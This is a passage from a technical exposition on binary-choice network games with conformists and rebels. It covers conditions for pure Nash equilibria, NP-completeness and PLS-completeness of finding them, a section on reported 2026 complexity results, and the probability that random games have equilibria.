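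(weight on own camp) + s_i h_i + O_i < (weight on the other camp).

This member would want to switch sides even if every outsider's influence favoured staying. In the example, nobody satisfies the inequality when the trios disagree. Each trio member has a weight of 2 on their own camp and none on the other. The seventh conformist has a weight of 1 on each trio, but the rebel might support staying, which is enough to keep the switch from being guaranteed.

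Suppose a group has no negative internal weights, is indecomposable, and satisfies I_i − |h_i| > O_i for every member, so that it can hold either option. Suppose also that, whichever option the group holds, the outsiders can always reach an equilibrium among themselves by switching to best responses. Then, from any starting profile, the players can reach an equilibrium of the whole game by switching to best responses one at a time.

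The proof first fixes the outsiders' choices and lets the members switch. By Alon's theorem, the members can reach an equilibrium of their part of the game because no weights between them are negative. Indecomposability rules out a split in this equilibrium, so all the members choose the same option. The proof then fixes the members' choices and lets the outsiders reach their own equilibrium. Nothing the outsiders do can give a member a reason to switch, so the result is an equilibrium of the whole game.

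In the first stage, for any starting split, a single sequence of switches brings the group to agreement whatever the outsiders choose, and it takes no more switches than the group has members. Vanelli and colleagues derive this stronger result from *Robust Coordination of Linear Threshold Dynamics on Directed Weighted Networks* (2021), which studies how a network reaches agreement under varying outside influences.

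If each turn goes to a randomly chosen player, the players eventually reach an equilibrium with probability 1, but they may not stay in equilibrium. If the outsiders' weights on one another are symmetric, there is a set of equilibria that the players can reach from any starting point and can't leave by switching to best responses. If the outsiders are only balanced, an indifferent outsider may switch and give another outsider a reason to move, so the players are no longer in equilibrium.

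Indecomposability is sufficient but not necessary. Arditti and colleagues give an example with two conformists and a rebel, all linked to one another with equal strength. When the conformists disagree, each could keep its choice if the rebel made the same one, so the pair is not indecomposable. But the rebel can match only one of them, and the other then wants to switch, so the conformists can always reach agreement.

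The same thing happens with the friends and the critics. When the friends are split two and two, each puts a weight of 1 on their own side and 2 on the other. The group is indecomposable only if 1 + 2w < 2, or w < 0.5. When w is between 0.5 and 1.5, this condition fails, but the friends can still reach agreement because the critics can't fully support both sides.

A split in a cohesive group can also be an equilibrium. Vanelli and colleagues describe a group of four conformists with inside weights of 4, 3, 3 and 3 and outside weights of 1. The game has an equilibrium in which all four agree and another in which they split two and two and every player strictly prefers their choice to the alternative.

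### When everyone influences everyone

Results are more precise for complete graphs, where every player responds to every other player. *On games with coordinating and anti-coordinating agents* (Vanelli, Arditti and colleagues, 2020) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium to exist when all the weights have the same size. Each player is either a conformist or a nonconformist and can have any threshold.

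The condition reduces the search from 2^N profiles to N + 1 cases, one for each possible number k of players who choose +1. In each case, a player who chooses +1 sees k − 1 others doing so, and a player who chooses −1 sees k. Comparing these two numbers with the thresholds either determines every conformist's choice or rules out an equilibrium with this k. It also determines the choice of every rebel except those whose thresholds lie between the two numbers, who can choose either option. If k has not been ruled out, an equilibrium exists when these rebels can bring the total to exactly k.

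The simplest case has no biases, so conformists want to be in the majority and rebels want to be in the minority. Let M be the sum of all the players' choices, and let every weight be 1 or −1. A conformist's payoff is s_i M − 1 and a rebel's payoff is 1 − s_i M. In an equilibrium, every conformist therefore has s_i M ≥ 1, and every rebel has s_i M ≤ 1.

If N is even, M is also even. With at least one conformist, M can't be zero, so one side must lead by at least 2. All the conformists must be on that side and all the rebels on the other, which requires at least two more conformists than rebels. For example, six players have an equilibrium if four are conformists and two are rebels, but not if there are three of each.

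If N is odd, an equilibrium always exists. When the conformists are in the majority, they can all choose one option while the rebels choose the other. Otherwise, enough rebels can join the conformists to give that side a lead of exactly 1. Every rebel on that side then sees the others split equally between the two options, so none gains by switching.

In these games, each conformist's inside weight is the number of other conformists, and its outside weight is the number of rebels. The group of all conformists is therefore cohesive exactly when conformists outnumber rebels. For even N with both types present, an equilibrium exists under exactly the same condition. For odd N, the cohesiveness test misses the equilibria in which conformists are a minority, all of which depend on ties.

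### Mixed populations on other networks

The first results for more general networks required links to run in both directions with equal strength. *Robustness of Nash Equilibria in Network Games* (2020) stated that an equilibrium exists if the conformists form a cohesive group. Arditti and colleagues extended the result to players with different thresholds and added a condition under which best responses lead to such an equilibrium. The 2025 theorems also allow one-way links, unequal weights, and players who want to match some players and differ from others.

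Rebels can play the role of the secure group too. Cao and colleagues consider networks of conformists, rebels and stubborn players, with equal weights and links in both directions. They prove that an equilibrium exists if any one of three conditions holds:

- No conformist has a link to a rebel.
- At least half of each conformist's neighbours are either conformists or stubborn players who choose a, where a is the same option for everyone.
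- The rebels can form two camps so that at least half of each rebel's neighbours are either rebels in the other camp or stubborn players who choose the other camp's option.

Under the first condition, the conformists and the rebels have separate potentials. Under the second, the conformists all choose a, and the remaining game among the rebels has a potential. Under the third, the two camps of rebels choose different options and the conformists respond. The rebels' network doesn't need to be structurally balanced, because a rebel can have some links within their own camp as long as their links to the other camp make up for them.

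At the opposite extreme, every link joins a conformist to a rebel. With weights of 1 and −1 and no biases, the game is antisymmetric, so every player is indifferent in any pure equilibrium. This requires every player to have an even number of neighbours, half choosing each option. *Equilibria in heterogeneous multi-strategy network games* (Pei, Cao and Zhang, 2026) proves this result and extends it to games with more than two options. If every conformist is linked to every rebel, an equilibrium exists exactly when the number of conformists and the number of rebels are both even. For example, with two conformists and two rebels, each group can split evenly between the options, but with three rebels the conformists can't be indifferent.

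As in the earlier example of the drivers, a conflict between just two players can prevent an equilibrium in a network of any size. Pei and colleagues show that this happens when a conformist and a rebel are linked and all their other neighbours are stubborn players, half choosing each option, because the stubborn neighbours' influences cancel.

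## How hard it is to decide whether a solution exists

Each existence theorem so far covers some games and leaves others undecided. Checking all 2^N profiles settles the question for every game, but it takes too long when N is large. Complexity theory gives a strong reason to doubt that any quick test works for every game.

A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in polynomial time. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a computer can translate every other problem in NP into it in polynomial time, so a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for solving them all.

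Here a proposed solution is a profile. With 100 players, checking one means computing 100 fields from at most 9,900 weights and comparing each field's sign with the player's choice, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. But there are roughly 10^30 profiles, and the general problem of deciding whether any profile passes this check is NP-complete. So **no polynomial-time test can tell exactly which games have a pure equilibrium, unless P**, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, **equals NP**. Leonidov and his co-authors wrote that the conditions for existence are not known. The same limit applies to checking any condition that is both necessary and sufficient.

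Listing the players' choices in a pure-strategy equilibrium gives a short proof that the game has one, but nobody knows a comparably short kind of proof that works for every game without one.

### Which games are hard

Gottlob, Greco and Scarcello (2005), in *Pure Nash Equilibria*, proved that deciding whether a pure-strategy equilibrium exists is NP-complete for games in general, even if each player's payoff depends on only a few others. That doesn't settle the pairwise case, because the difficulty might have come from preferences that no weighted sum can express, such as wanting to go out exactly when two friends make the same choice.

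Irfan and Ortiz proved that deciding whether a solution exists is NP-complete for linear influence games, their name for the game studied here. The problem stays NP-complete when the network is bipartite, meaning that the players form two groups and all links run between the groups. Neural network researchers had a similar result much earlier. Floréen and Orponen (1989), in *On the Computational Complexity of Analyzing Hopfield Nets*, credit a 1988 report by Godbeer, Lipscomb and Luby with showing that it is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) to tell whether a network with asymmetric weights has a stable state.

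The problem can be hard even when all players follow the same rule. In the public goods games of Papadimitriou and Peng, suppose each player produces the good exactly when fewer than t of the players whose goods they can use are producing it. Deciding whether a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium exists is then NP-complete for every fixed t of 1 or more. These players are all nonconformists, and only the directed network varies. When t is 1, the problem remains NP-complete even if each player can use the goods of at most three others and each player's good is available to at most three others.

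### Turning a logic problem into a game

The standard way to prove that a problem in NP is NP-complete is to translate a known NP-complete problem, usually 3-SAT, into it. A 3-SAT formula has variables that can be true or false, and clauses that each list three literals. A literal is a variable or its negation, and a clause holds if at least one of its literals is true. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause hold.

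The construction below follows the same plan as Papadimitriou and Peng's proof, but uses matching pennies instead of a directed ring of three players.

For each variable, take two players who want to match each other, with weights of 1, and who ignore everyone else. In equilibrium, they both choose +1, representing true, or both choose −1, representing false. A single player with no bias could also represent the variable, but would always be indifferent.

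For each clause, take two more players, a and b. Player b only wants to differ from a. Player a wants to match b, has a bias of 3, and also responds to one player from each of the clause's three variables, with a weight of 1 for a plain variable and −1 for a negated one. For the clause "x or not y or z", the fields are

f_a = 3 + s_x − s_y + s_z + s_b and f_b = −s_a.

Each true literal adds 1 to player a's field and each false one subtracts 1.

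| True literals in the clause | Player a's field | Outcome for a and b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | s_b | matching pennies, so no equilibrium |
| 1 | 2 + s_b | a chooses +1, b chooses −1 |
| 2 | 4 + s_b | a chooses +1, b chooses −1 |
| 3 | 6 + s_b | a chooses +1, b chooses −1 |

If all three literals are false, they cancel the bias exactly and the pair has no pure equilibrium. If at least one is true, player a chooses +1 whatever player b does. The game therefore has a pure equilibrium exactly when some assignment satisfies every clause. A formula with n variables and m clauses becomes a game with 2n + 2m players, so the translation is quick, and any quick test for equilibria would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

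No field in this game can be zero, so the problem is hard even without ties. Irfan and Ortiz's construction, by contrast, relies on ties. It has one player per variable and one per clause, and the two weights between a clause player and each of its variable players have opposite signs. When a clause is not satisfied, its player switches to the lower option, which gives the clause's variable players a reason to switch. Once one of them does, the clause player switches back. In every equilibrium of their game, all the clause players choose the higher option and all the variable players are indifferent.

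### Equilibria with particular people in them

A health official might ask whether there is an equilibrium in which certain people get vaccinated, or in which at least k people do. Irfan and Ortiz proved that both questions are NP-complete. Unlike the question of whether any equilibrium exists, they can be hard even in a game that obviously has one.

The proof starts from an NP-complete puzzle that can be stated in terms of committees. Given a list of three-person committees that share members, the task is to select people so that every committee has exactly one selected member. In the game, each person is a player who is willing to choose +1 only if nobody else on a shared committee does. Each committee is also a player, who chooses +1 when at least one of its members does. No committee can have two members at +1 in equilibrium, so an equilibrium with every committee player at +1 exists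 only if the puzzle has a solution. The game always has an equilibrium in which every player chooses −1.

For the version that requires a minimum number of players at +1, Irfan and Ortiz give each of the m committee players m − 1 followers who copy that player's action. An equilibrium can then have m² players at +1 only if every committee player plays +1.

Both questions are easy when no weight is negative, because it is enough to find the highest equilibrium and look at who chooses +1.

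### Solving a chain

NP-completeness is a statement about the worst cases, and the shape of the network can make a game much easier. Suppose four players stand in a line and respond only to their neighbours:

f_1 = s_2

f_2 = −1 + s_1 + s_3

f_3 = −2s_2 + 3s_4

f_4 = s_3.

Players 2 and 3 put weights of opposite signs on each other, so the game has no potential of the kinds tested earlier, and it contains a negative cycle. We can still solve it by working from left to right. For each pair of neighbours, we list the choices for which everyone up to and including the left-hand player is playing a best response.

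| Players | Choices that remain possible | Why the others fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | (+1, +1), (−1, −1) | player 1 wants to match player 2 |
| 2 and 3 | (+1, +1), (−1, +1), (−1, −1) | at (+1, −1), player 1 must choose +1, so f_2 = −1 |
| 3 and 4 | (+1, +1), (−1, −1) | at (+1, −1), f_3 is −5 or −1; at (−1, +1), it is 5 |

Player 4 wants to match player 3, so both possibilities in the last row work. We read the table backwards. If players 3 and 4 choose −1, so must the other two. If players 3 and 4 choose +1, player 2 can choose either option and player 1 copies player 2. The three equilibria are (−1, −1, −1, −1), (+1, +1, +1, +1) and (−1, −1, +1, +1). If player 4 wanted to differ from player 3 instead, neither possibility in the last row would work, and the game would have no pure equilibrium.

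This method is called dynamic programming. Each step checks at most eight combinations of three neighbouring choices, so a chain of 100 players takes about 800 checks.

### Trees and networks that resemble them

The same method works on any tree, starting at the tips and moving inwards. If a player has 30 neighbours, those neighbours have about a billion combinations of choices, but Irfan and Ortiz avoid trying them all. They fix the player's choice, after which each branch allows its nearest player one option, both or neither. If some branch allows neither, the fixed choice can't be part of an equilibrium. Where a branch allows both, they pick the option that gives the fixed choice more support. If the fixed choice still isn't a best response, no other combination can make it one. The total number of steps is proportional to the number of players times the largest number of neighbours any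 player has.

Treewidth measures how far a network is from being a tree. A tree has treewidth 1, a ring has treewidth 2, and a network that links every pair of N players has treewidth N − 1. We can solve a ring by fixing one player's choice, solving the remaining players as a chain, and then repeating this for the other choice. Similarly, we can work through a network of treewidth w while keeping track of about w players at once.

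Gottlob and colleagues proved that the existence problem takes polynomial time if the treewidth stays below a fixed limit and every player has few neighbours, which can mean a number that grows with the logarithm of the game's size. For pairwise games, low treewidth isn't enough without the limit on neighbours. To see this, take whole numbers a_1, …, a_n with total T, and for each one a player who has no bias and ignores everyone else. Let S = Σ_i a_i s_i, and add two pairs of players with fields

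f_A = S + (T + 1)(1 + s_A′) and f_A′ = −s_A,

f_B = −S + (T + 1)(1 + s_B′) and f_B′ = −s_B.

The rule for two players implies that the first pair can be in equilibrium only if S is at least zero, and the second only if S is at most zero. The game therefore has an equilibrium exactly when the numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. Deciding whether such a split exists is the NP-complete problem Partition, so deciding whether an equilibrium exists is NP-hard even when the network has a treewidth of only 2.

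The difficulty in this example comes from numbers with many digits. If the weights are small whole numbers, the running total of each player's field has few possible values, so dynamic programming can keep track of it. In a public goods game the totals are counts of producers, and Papadimitriou and Peng give polynomial-time algorithms for such games on networks of bounded treewidth.

### Finding an equilibrium when weights are symmetric

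With symmetric weights, a pure-strategy equilibrium always exists, and players will reach one by making profitable switches one at a time, but this may take a long time.

If the weights and biases are whole numbers, each profitable switch raises the potential V by at least 2. V lies between −M and M, where M is the sum of the absolute values of all the biases and weights, counting each pair once, so the process ends after at most M switches. For 100 players with weights of 1 or −1 and no biases, this limit is 4,950. If the weights have many digits, however, M can be exponentially large compared with the length of the game's description.

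The relevant complexity class, PLS (polynomial local search), contains problems that ask for a local optimum, which is a solution that no small change can improve. For these problems, a computer can quickly either find an improving change or confirm that none exists. A problem is PLS-complete if every other problem in PLS translates into it. Alejandro Schäffer and Mihalis Yannakakis proved in 1991 that finding a stable state of a Hopfield network with symmetric weights is PLS-complete, so finding a pure equilibrium of the corresponding game is too. A polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in PLS, and most complexity theorists doubt that such a method exists.

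Schäffer and Yannakakis also showed that some games have starting profiles from which every sequence of profitable switches is exponentially long, regardless of the order in which players move. But when no weight is negative, some order of turns always reaches an equilibrium with at most one switch per player.

The exponentially slow games require delicately balanced weights. In smoothed analysis, a small random amount is added to each weight of a game, whose original weights may be the worst possible. Long runs of switches that each raise V by a minute amount then become very unlikely. For potentials without biases, Michael Etscheid and Heiko Röglin proved in 2014 that the expected number of switches is at most about N^(log N), up to a constant in the exponent, which is far below exponential. In 2017 Omer Angel, Sébastien Bubeck, Yuval Peres and Fan Wei proved a polynomial bound for networks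 that link every pair. Xi Chen and colleagues lowered the bound for general networks in 2020 to about N^√(log N), up to a constant in the exponent. These bounds hold for any order of profitable switches. A modeller whose weights contain some random error is therefore unlikely to encounter an exponentially slow game.

The sign equations behave differently if they include self-influence terms J_ii, which the game leaves out. Floréen and Orponen showed that if some J_ii are negative, deciding whether a solution exists is NP-complete even when the weights are symmetric.

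### Finding the highest potential

Any local maximum of the potential V is an equilibrium, but finding the profile with the highest V can be harder. *Complexity of Efficient Outcomes in Binary-Action Polymatrix Games* (Deligkas, Eiben and colleagues, 2023) shows that finding that profile takes polynomial time in coordination games, where neighbours want to match, but is NP-hard in anti-coordination games, where they want to differ.

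With positive weights, a profile loses potential on every link between a player at +1 and a player at −1. The profile with the highest potential therefore splits the network into two groups so that the links between them have the smallest total weight, with biases represented as links to two extra players fixed at +1 and −1. This is the minimum-cut problem, and fast algorithms for it have existed for decades. With negative weights, the links between the two groups must instead have the largest total weight in absolute value. This is the maximum-cut problem, or Max-Cut, which is NP-hard. Deligkas and colleagues also proved that finding the equilibrium with the highest total payoff is NP-hard even in simple coordination games.

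### Counting equilibria

Counting equilibria can be hard even where finding one is easy. The class #P consists of the problems of counting solutions to NP problems, and a #P-complete problem is as hard as any in the class. In the game built from a 3-SAT formula, each equilibrium corresponds to exactly one assignment that satisfies every clause. Counting those assignments is #P-complete, so counting equilibria is too.

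Irfan and Ortiz proved that counting equilibria remains #P-complete on a star, a tree in which everyone is linked to one central player. The central player can represent a bag with a weight limit, and the other players can represent items. If the bag player chooses +1, every item is indifferent between going in (+1) and staying out (−1). If the bag player chooses −1, every item prefers to stay out. The bag player prefers +1 when the chosen items are within the limit and −1 when they are too heavy. No equilibrium has the bag player at −1, because all the items would stay out and the bag player would then prefer +1. So there is one equilibrium for each set of items that fits in the bag. The empty bag is an easy one to find, but counting all the sets that fit is #P-complete.

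Floréen and Orponen proved the same for symmetric weights without biases. Their game has two leading players and an even number of followers. Each follower wants to match the first leader and differ from the second, with equal strength, and wants much less strongly to differ from the other followers. If the leaders disagree, all the followers side with the first leader, which gives two equilibria. If the leaders agree, their influences on the followers cancel. The first leader wants to match the followers and the second wants to differ from them, so both can be content only if the followers' influences on them also cancel. Each follower's influence includes a number from a list, and these influences cancel only when the followers split into two groups of equal size whose numbers have equal sums. Deciding whether the game has a third equilibrium is therefore NP-complete, and counting its equilibria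 is #P-complete.

### The results of October 2026

Some hardness results rest on assumptions stronger than P ≠ NP. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of one such assumption, the Unique Games Conjecture, and a refutation of another, the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

A "unique game" in this sense is a set of constraints, each linking two variables so that the value of one determines the value of the other. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), the conjecture was roughly that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard, even when a poor approximation is enough. Aaronson explains in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, it is NP-hard to do even slightly better than semidefinite programming, a standard approximation method.

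Max-Cut is one of these problems. An algorithm by Michel Goemans and David Williamson finds a partition with at least 87.8% of the largest possible weight between the groups. Earlier work showed that guaranteeing any higher percentage is NP-hard if the Unique Games Conjecture is true, and that result no longer depends on a conjecture.

The guarantee applies to the weight between the groups, not to V. With weights of −1, as in unfriendly partitions, V is twice the number of links between the groups minus the total number of links. If the best partition has 60% of the links between the groups, V is 20% of the total. A partition with 87.8% as many links between the groups has 52.7% of all links there, so its V is 5.4% of the total, about a quarter of the maximum. The threshold also doesn't apply to the difficulty of finding an equilibrium, since an equilibrium doesn't need the highest V.

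The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0, where n is the number of variables. If it were true, reductions like the one above would imply that deciding whether a pure-strategy equilibrium exists takes time exponential in the number of players. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as 2^(O(n log log n / √log n)), times a polynomial. The exponent grows more slowly than n, so the hypothesis is false. Anthropic released another subexponential algorithm in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

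Running-time lower bounds that assumed the hypothesis, or the stronger version that was disproved with it, may still be true but need new proofs. For example, the stronger version implied that dynamic programming for Max-Cut on networks of treewidth w, which takes about 2^w steps times a polynomial, was close to the best possible.

OpenAI's algorithm also works for k-SAT, where clauses have up to k literals, for any fixed k. It therefore applies directly to binary-choice games in which each player responds to at most d others, for fixed d. Whether a player is at a best response then depends on at most d + 1 choices, so clauses with at most d + 1 literals can exclude every combination in which the player would gain by switching. The resulting formula has one variable per player, so the algorithm can decide whether an N-player game has an equilibrium, and count its equilibria, in time subexponential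 in N. If players respond to many others, expressing the weighted sums with short clauses requires extra variables, which can cancel the speedup.

The algorithm makes no practical difference. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it amounts to trying every assignment on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. Fortnow (2026), in *Another Step Towards Optiland*, predicts that no version of it will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, a method that existing 3-SAT programs use.

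The NP-completeness results do not depend on either assumption. P versus NP was still open in November 2026, and Fortnow (2026) wrote in *Open No More* that none of the results released in early October bring an answer closer.

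## How often random games have a solution

The difficulty of the existence problem doesn't show how common pure equilibria are, so we can draw the payoffs at random and calculate the chance that a game has at least one. This chance depends on how we draw the payoffs, and most of all on whether the two weights between a pair of players tend to have the same sign.

### Independent payoffs

The usual benchmark has no pairwise structure. Each player's payoff in each of the 2^N profiles is drawn independently from a continuous distribution, so there are no ties. Whatever the others choose, each player is equally likely to prefer either option. A profile is a pure equilibrium when all N players are best responding, which happens with probability 1/2^N. There are 2^N profiles, so the expected number of pure equilibria is exactly 1.

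Rinott and Scarsini, in *On the number of pure strategy Nash equilibria in random games*, studied how the number of equilibria varies around this average. As the number of players grows, the distribution of the equilibrium count approaches a Poisson distribution with mean 1, the usual distribution for counts of rare, nearly independent events. They aren't fully independent here, because two profiles that differ in only one player's choice can't both be equilibria. But each profile has only N such neighbours among the 2^N profiles, so this makes little difference in large games.

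| Number of pure equilibria | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of large games | 36.8% | 36.8% | 18.4% | 8.0% |

**A large game with independent payoffs has a pure equilibrium with probability 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.** With two players the probability is 7/8, since one game in eight is a version of matching pennies.

Ties make equilibria much more common. *Pure Nash Equilibria and Best-Response Dynamics in Random Games* (Amiet, Collevecchio and colleagues, 2019) studies games in which a player's two actions give equal payoffs with probability α. At any given outcome, the probability that a player has no reason to switch is then (1 + α)/2, so the expected number of equilibria in a game with N players is (1 + α)^N. The paper proves that the actual number is close to this average in almost all large games, for any α above zero. If every payoff is +1 or −1 with equal probability,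 for example, α is 1/2 and a game with 15 players has about 438 equilibria on average. But in nearly all large games of this kind, every equilibrium leaves at least one player indifferent.

### Sparse networks

In the benchmark, each player's payoff depends on everyone's choices. Daskalakis, Dimakis and Mossel (2011), in *Connectivity and Equilibrium in Random Games*, place the players on a network and let each payoff depend only on the choices of the player and their neighbours. Payoffs are otherwise independent and random. The expected number of equilibria is still exactly 1 on any network, by the same argument as before, but the chance that one exists can be very different from the benchmark.

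They consider networks in which every pair of players has the same chance of a link. With N players, the results depend on how the average number of neighbours compares with log N, the natural logarithm:

- Above about 2 log N, the number of equilibria approaches the same Poisson distribution as in the benchmark, so about 63% of games have one.
- Below about ½ log N, the chance of an equilibrium goes to zero as the game grows, unless the network has hardly any links.
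- If the whole network has only a handful of links, an equilibrium exists with a probability that stays above zero. Without any links, it always exists.

For 10,000 players, the two thresholds are about 18 and 5 neighbours. Daskalakis and colleagues left the range between them open.

In the middle case, games almost never have an equilibrium because some pairs of players are linked only to each other. With 10,000 players and one neighbour each on average, there are about 680 such pairs. One in eight, or about 85, play matching pennies, and a single pair that does is enough to rule out an equilibrium. The same argument works for pairwise games with independent weights and no biases, where half of the isolated pairs play matching pennies. Lines and grids have no isolated pairs, but Daskalakis and colleagues found that large games on them also almost never have an equilibrium. These networks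 are likely to contain two neighbours who play matching pennies whatever the players around them do.

The average number of equilibria stays at 1 even though almost no game has any, because the few games that have equilibria have many. Suppose 100 players form 50 separate pairs with independent payoffs. The whole game has an equilibrium only if every pair has one, which happens with probability (7/8)^50, or about 0.13%. The number of equilibria in the whole game is the product of the numbers in the pairs, and it averages about 800 among games that have any.

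One-way links lead to a different result. Marcus, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed points of Boolean networks with sparse connections*, studied networks of on/off components with an average of C randomly chosen inputs each. When one component influences another, the second rarely influences the first, so few pairs could play matching pennies. In one model, where each component follows a random rule that need not be a weighted sum, the average number of fixed points is 1 for every C. But at C = 2, the chance that any exists goes to zero as the network grows, while the average of the squared number of fixed points goes to infinity.

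The rule for directed rings explains why. When C is below 2, updating all the components together fixes almost all of them at constant values, and the only ones left undecided are in a few separate rings or downstream of them. A ring with a positive product doubles the number of fixed points, and a ring with a negative product leaves none. The number of undecided rings of length L has a Poisson distribution with mean (C/2)^L / L, and half of them are negative. The chance that there are no negative rings is therefore

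exp(−½ Σ_L (C/2)^L / L) = √(1 − C/2),

which is 71% at C = 1, 22% at C = 1.9 and zero at C = 2.

Marcus and colleagues studied a second model, in which a component is on exactly when all its inputs are off. They again found that the average number of solutions stays finite while the chance that one exists goes to zero. This model is the simplest of Papadimitriou and Peng's public goods games, so the effect also occurs in games with pairwise interactions.

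### Pairwise games with independent weights

Suppose that every player influences every other player, payoffs are pairwise with no biases, and we draw each weight independently from a normal distribution with mean zero. The same N − 1 weights then determine player i's response to all 2^(N−1) combinations of the others' choices, so these responses are not independent of one another, whereas in the benchmark they are.

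The expected number of equilibria is nevertheless the same. In any given profile, player i's payoff is

s_i f_i = Σ_j J_ij s_i s_j,

a sum of independent normal variables with mean zero. It is positive with probability 1/2. No weight appears in more than one player's payoff, so the N payoffs are independent and all of them are positive with probability 1/2^N. Multiplying by the 2^N profiles gives an expected number of exactly 1.

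Fixed biases do not change the average number of pure equilibria. Reversing another player's choice only changes the sign of one random term in player i's field, so the field has the same distribution in every profile. If it is positive with probability p_i, then +1 is a best response with probability p_i and −1 with probability 1 − p_i. Adding up the probabilities that each of the 2^N profiles is an equilibrium gives a product of N factors, each equal to p_i + (1 − p_i) = 1, so the average is 1.

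However, biases do affect the chance that an equilibrium exists. If they are large enough to make everyone stubborn, every game has exactly one equilibrium. Without biases, equilibria come in opposite pairs, so if a share p of games have equilibria, the average number must be at least 2p. Since the average is 1, p is at most 1/2. **At least half of all games with independent weights and no biases therefore have no pure equilibrium.**

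Exactly half of random two-player games have an equilibrium. The same is true with three players, because the larger of a player's two weights determines the sign of the field. Each player in effect responds to only one other, and these responses contain a single cycle, which is equally likely to be positive or negative. With four players, some games have four or six equilibria, and the share with at least one falls to 48.2%.

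### A lower bound

For larger games, we can find a lower bound by working out how often two different equilibria occur together. Let K be the number of opposite pairs of equilibria in a game, which is 1/2 on average. The quantity K − K(K − 1)/2 is zero when K is zero and never exceeds 1, so its average can't exceed the probability that K is at least 1. This gives

P(an equilibrium exists) ≥ 1/2 − M/8,

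where M is the expected number of ordered pairs of equilibria that are neither identical nor opposite. The 8 is there because any two opposite pairs produce eight such ordered pairs.

*On the number of limit cycles in asymmetric neural networks* (Hwang, Folli and colleagues, 2019) provides M through a calculation made for a different purpose. It calculates how often parallel updating leads from a profile x to a profile y and then back to x. For independent weights, this is exactly as likely as x and y both being equilibria, because the probabilities match for each player separately. If player i makes the same choice in x and y, both events place the same requirements on i's fields. If the choices differ, reversing the signs of all of i's weights turns one event's requirements into the other's without changing their probability.

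| Players | Expected number M | Share of games with an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.28 | 46.5% to 50% |
| 10 | 0.79 | 40.2% to 50% |
| 20 | 1.29 | 33.9% to 50% |
| Limit of large N | 1.46 | 31.8% to 50% |

The limit of M is π e^(−2/π) / (π − 2). At intermediate sizes M is slightly above this value, so the lower bound is a little below 31.8%. Large games with independent weights and no biases therefore have a pure equilibrium roughly a third to a half of the time, compared with 63% in the benchmark.

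Equilibria are concentrated in fewer games than they would be if the number of opposite pairs followed a Poisson distribution with the same mean, 1/2. More games have no opposite pairs, and some have several. Under the Poisson distribution, M would approach 1 instead of 1.46.

These results assume that there are no ties. If every weight is +1 or −1 with equal probability, ties can't occur with 100 players, so the expected number of equilibria is exactly 1. With 101 players, each field is zero with probability about 0.0796, and the expected number rises to about 1.0796^101, or 2,290.

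### When the two weights in a pair are related

In most social settings, J_ij and J_ji are not independent. For example, friends tend to want to match each other, and rivals tend to want to differ. The symmetry parameter η is the correlation between the two weights. It is 1 for symmetric weights, 0 for independent weights and −1 for antisymmetric weights.

Correlation between players' payoffs also affects the number of equilibria in the benchmark. Rinott and Scarsini kept different profiles independent but let the players' payoffs within a profile be correlated. A positive correlation means that a profile that is good for one player is more likely to be good for the others. According to Amiet and colleagues, Rinott and Scarsini found that as such games grow, the number of equilibria rises without limit if the correlation is positive and goes to zero if it is negative.

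In the pairwise game, η has a similar effect. Renaming the options can turn any profile into the one where everyone chooses +1 without changing the distribution of the weights, so every profile has the same chance of being an equilibrium. That chance is the probability that all N fields are positive when everyone chooses +1. The fields of players i and j are correlated only through J_ij and J_ji, so their correlation is η/(N − 1). This is tiny in a large game, but the combined effect is large because there are so many pairs.

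When η is positive, we can write each field as the sum of a part common to all players and a part specific to that player. A larger common part makes every field more likely to be positive, but it is also less likely to occur. Measure its size by a number x. In a large game, the probability of a given x is roughly e^(−Nηx²/2), and each field is then positive with probability Φ(ηx), where Φ is the normal distribution function. Multiplying by the number of profiles gives

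2^N × e^(−Nηx²/2) × Φ(ηx)^N.

The value of x that makes this product largest determines how fast the expected number grows. The expected number is therefore roughly e^(gN), with growth rate

**g = −ηx²/2 + log 2 + log Φ(ηx), where x Φ(ηx) = φ(ηx).**

Here φ is the normal density, and setting the derivative with respect to x equal to zero gives the second equation. For symmetric weights, x is 0.506 and Φ(x) is 0.694, so g = −0.128 + 0.693 − 0.366 = 0.199. Tanaka and Edwards found the same value for spin glasses in 1980. Hwang and colleagues derived the formula by another method, which also covers negative η. They showed that the rate is the same for any distribution of the weights that is symmetric around zero and has a finite variance.

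With two or three players and no ties, a game has either no equilibrium or exactly two, so the probability that one exists is half the expected number of equilibria. This probability is ½ + arcsin(η)/π for two players and ½ + 3 arcsin(η/2)/π for three.

| η | Chance of existence, 2 players | Chance of existence, 3 players | Growth rate g | e^(gN) for 100 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0.199 | 450 million |
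| 0.5 | 66.7% | 74.1% | 0.122 | 195,000 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 33.3% | 25.9% | −0.241 | 3.5 × 10^−11 |
| −1 | 0% | 0% | −∞ | 0 |

Even 450 million equilibria are only about one in 3 × 10^21 of the 10^30 profiles, and whether players would reach any of them is a separate question. The last row agrees with the earlier argument that antisymmetric games without biases almost never have a pure equilibrium.

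The expected number of equilibria grows exponentially with the number of players when η is positive and shrinks exponentially when η is negative. Bastolla and Parisi, in *Relaxation, closing probabilities and transition from oscillatory to chaotic attractors*, therefore describe η = 0, where the weights are independent, as a peculiar case. When η is close to zero, g is approximately η/π, so even a slight correlation matters in a large game. With 1,000 players, η = 0.01 raises the expected number of equilibria from 1 to about 24, and η = −0.01 lowers it to about 0.04.

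### Average and typical games

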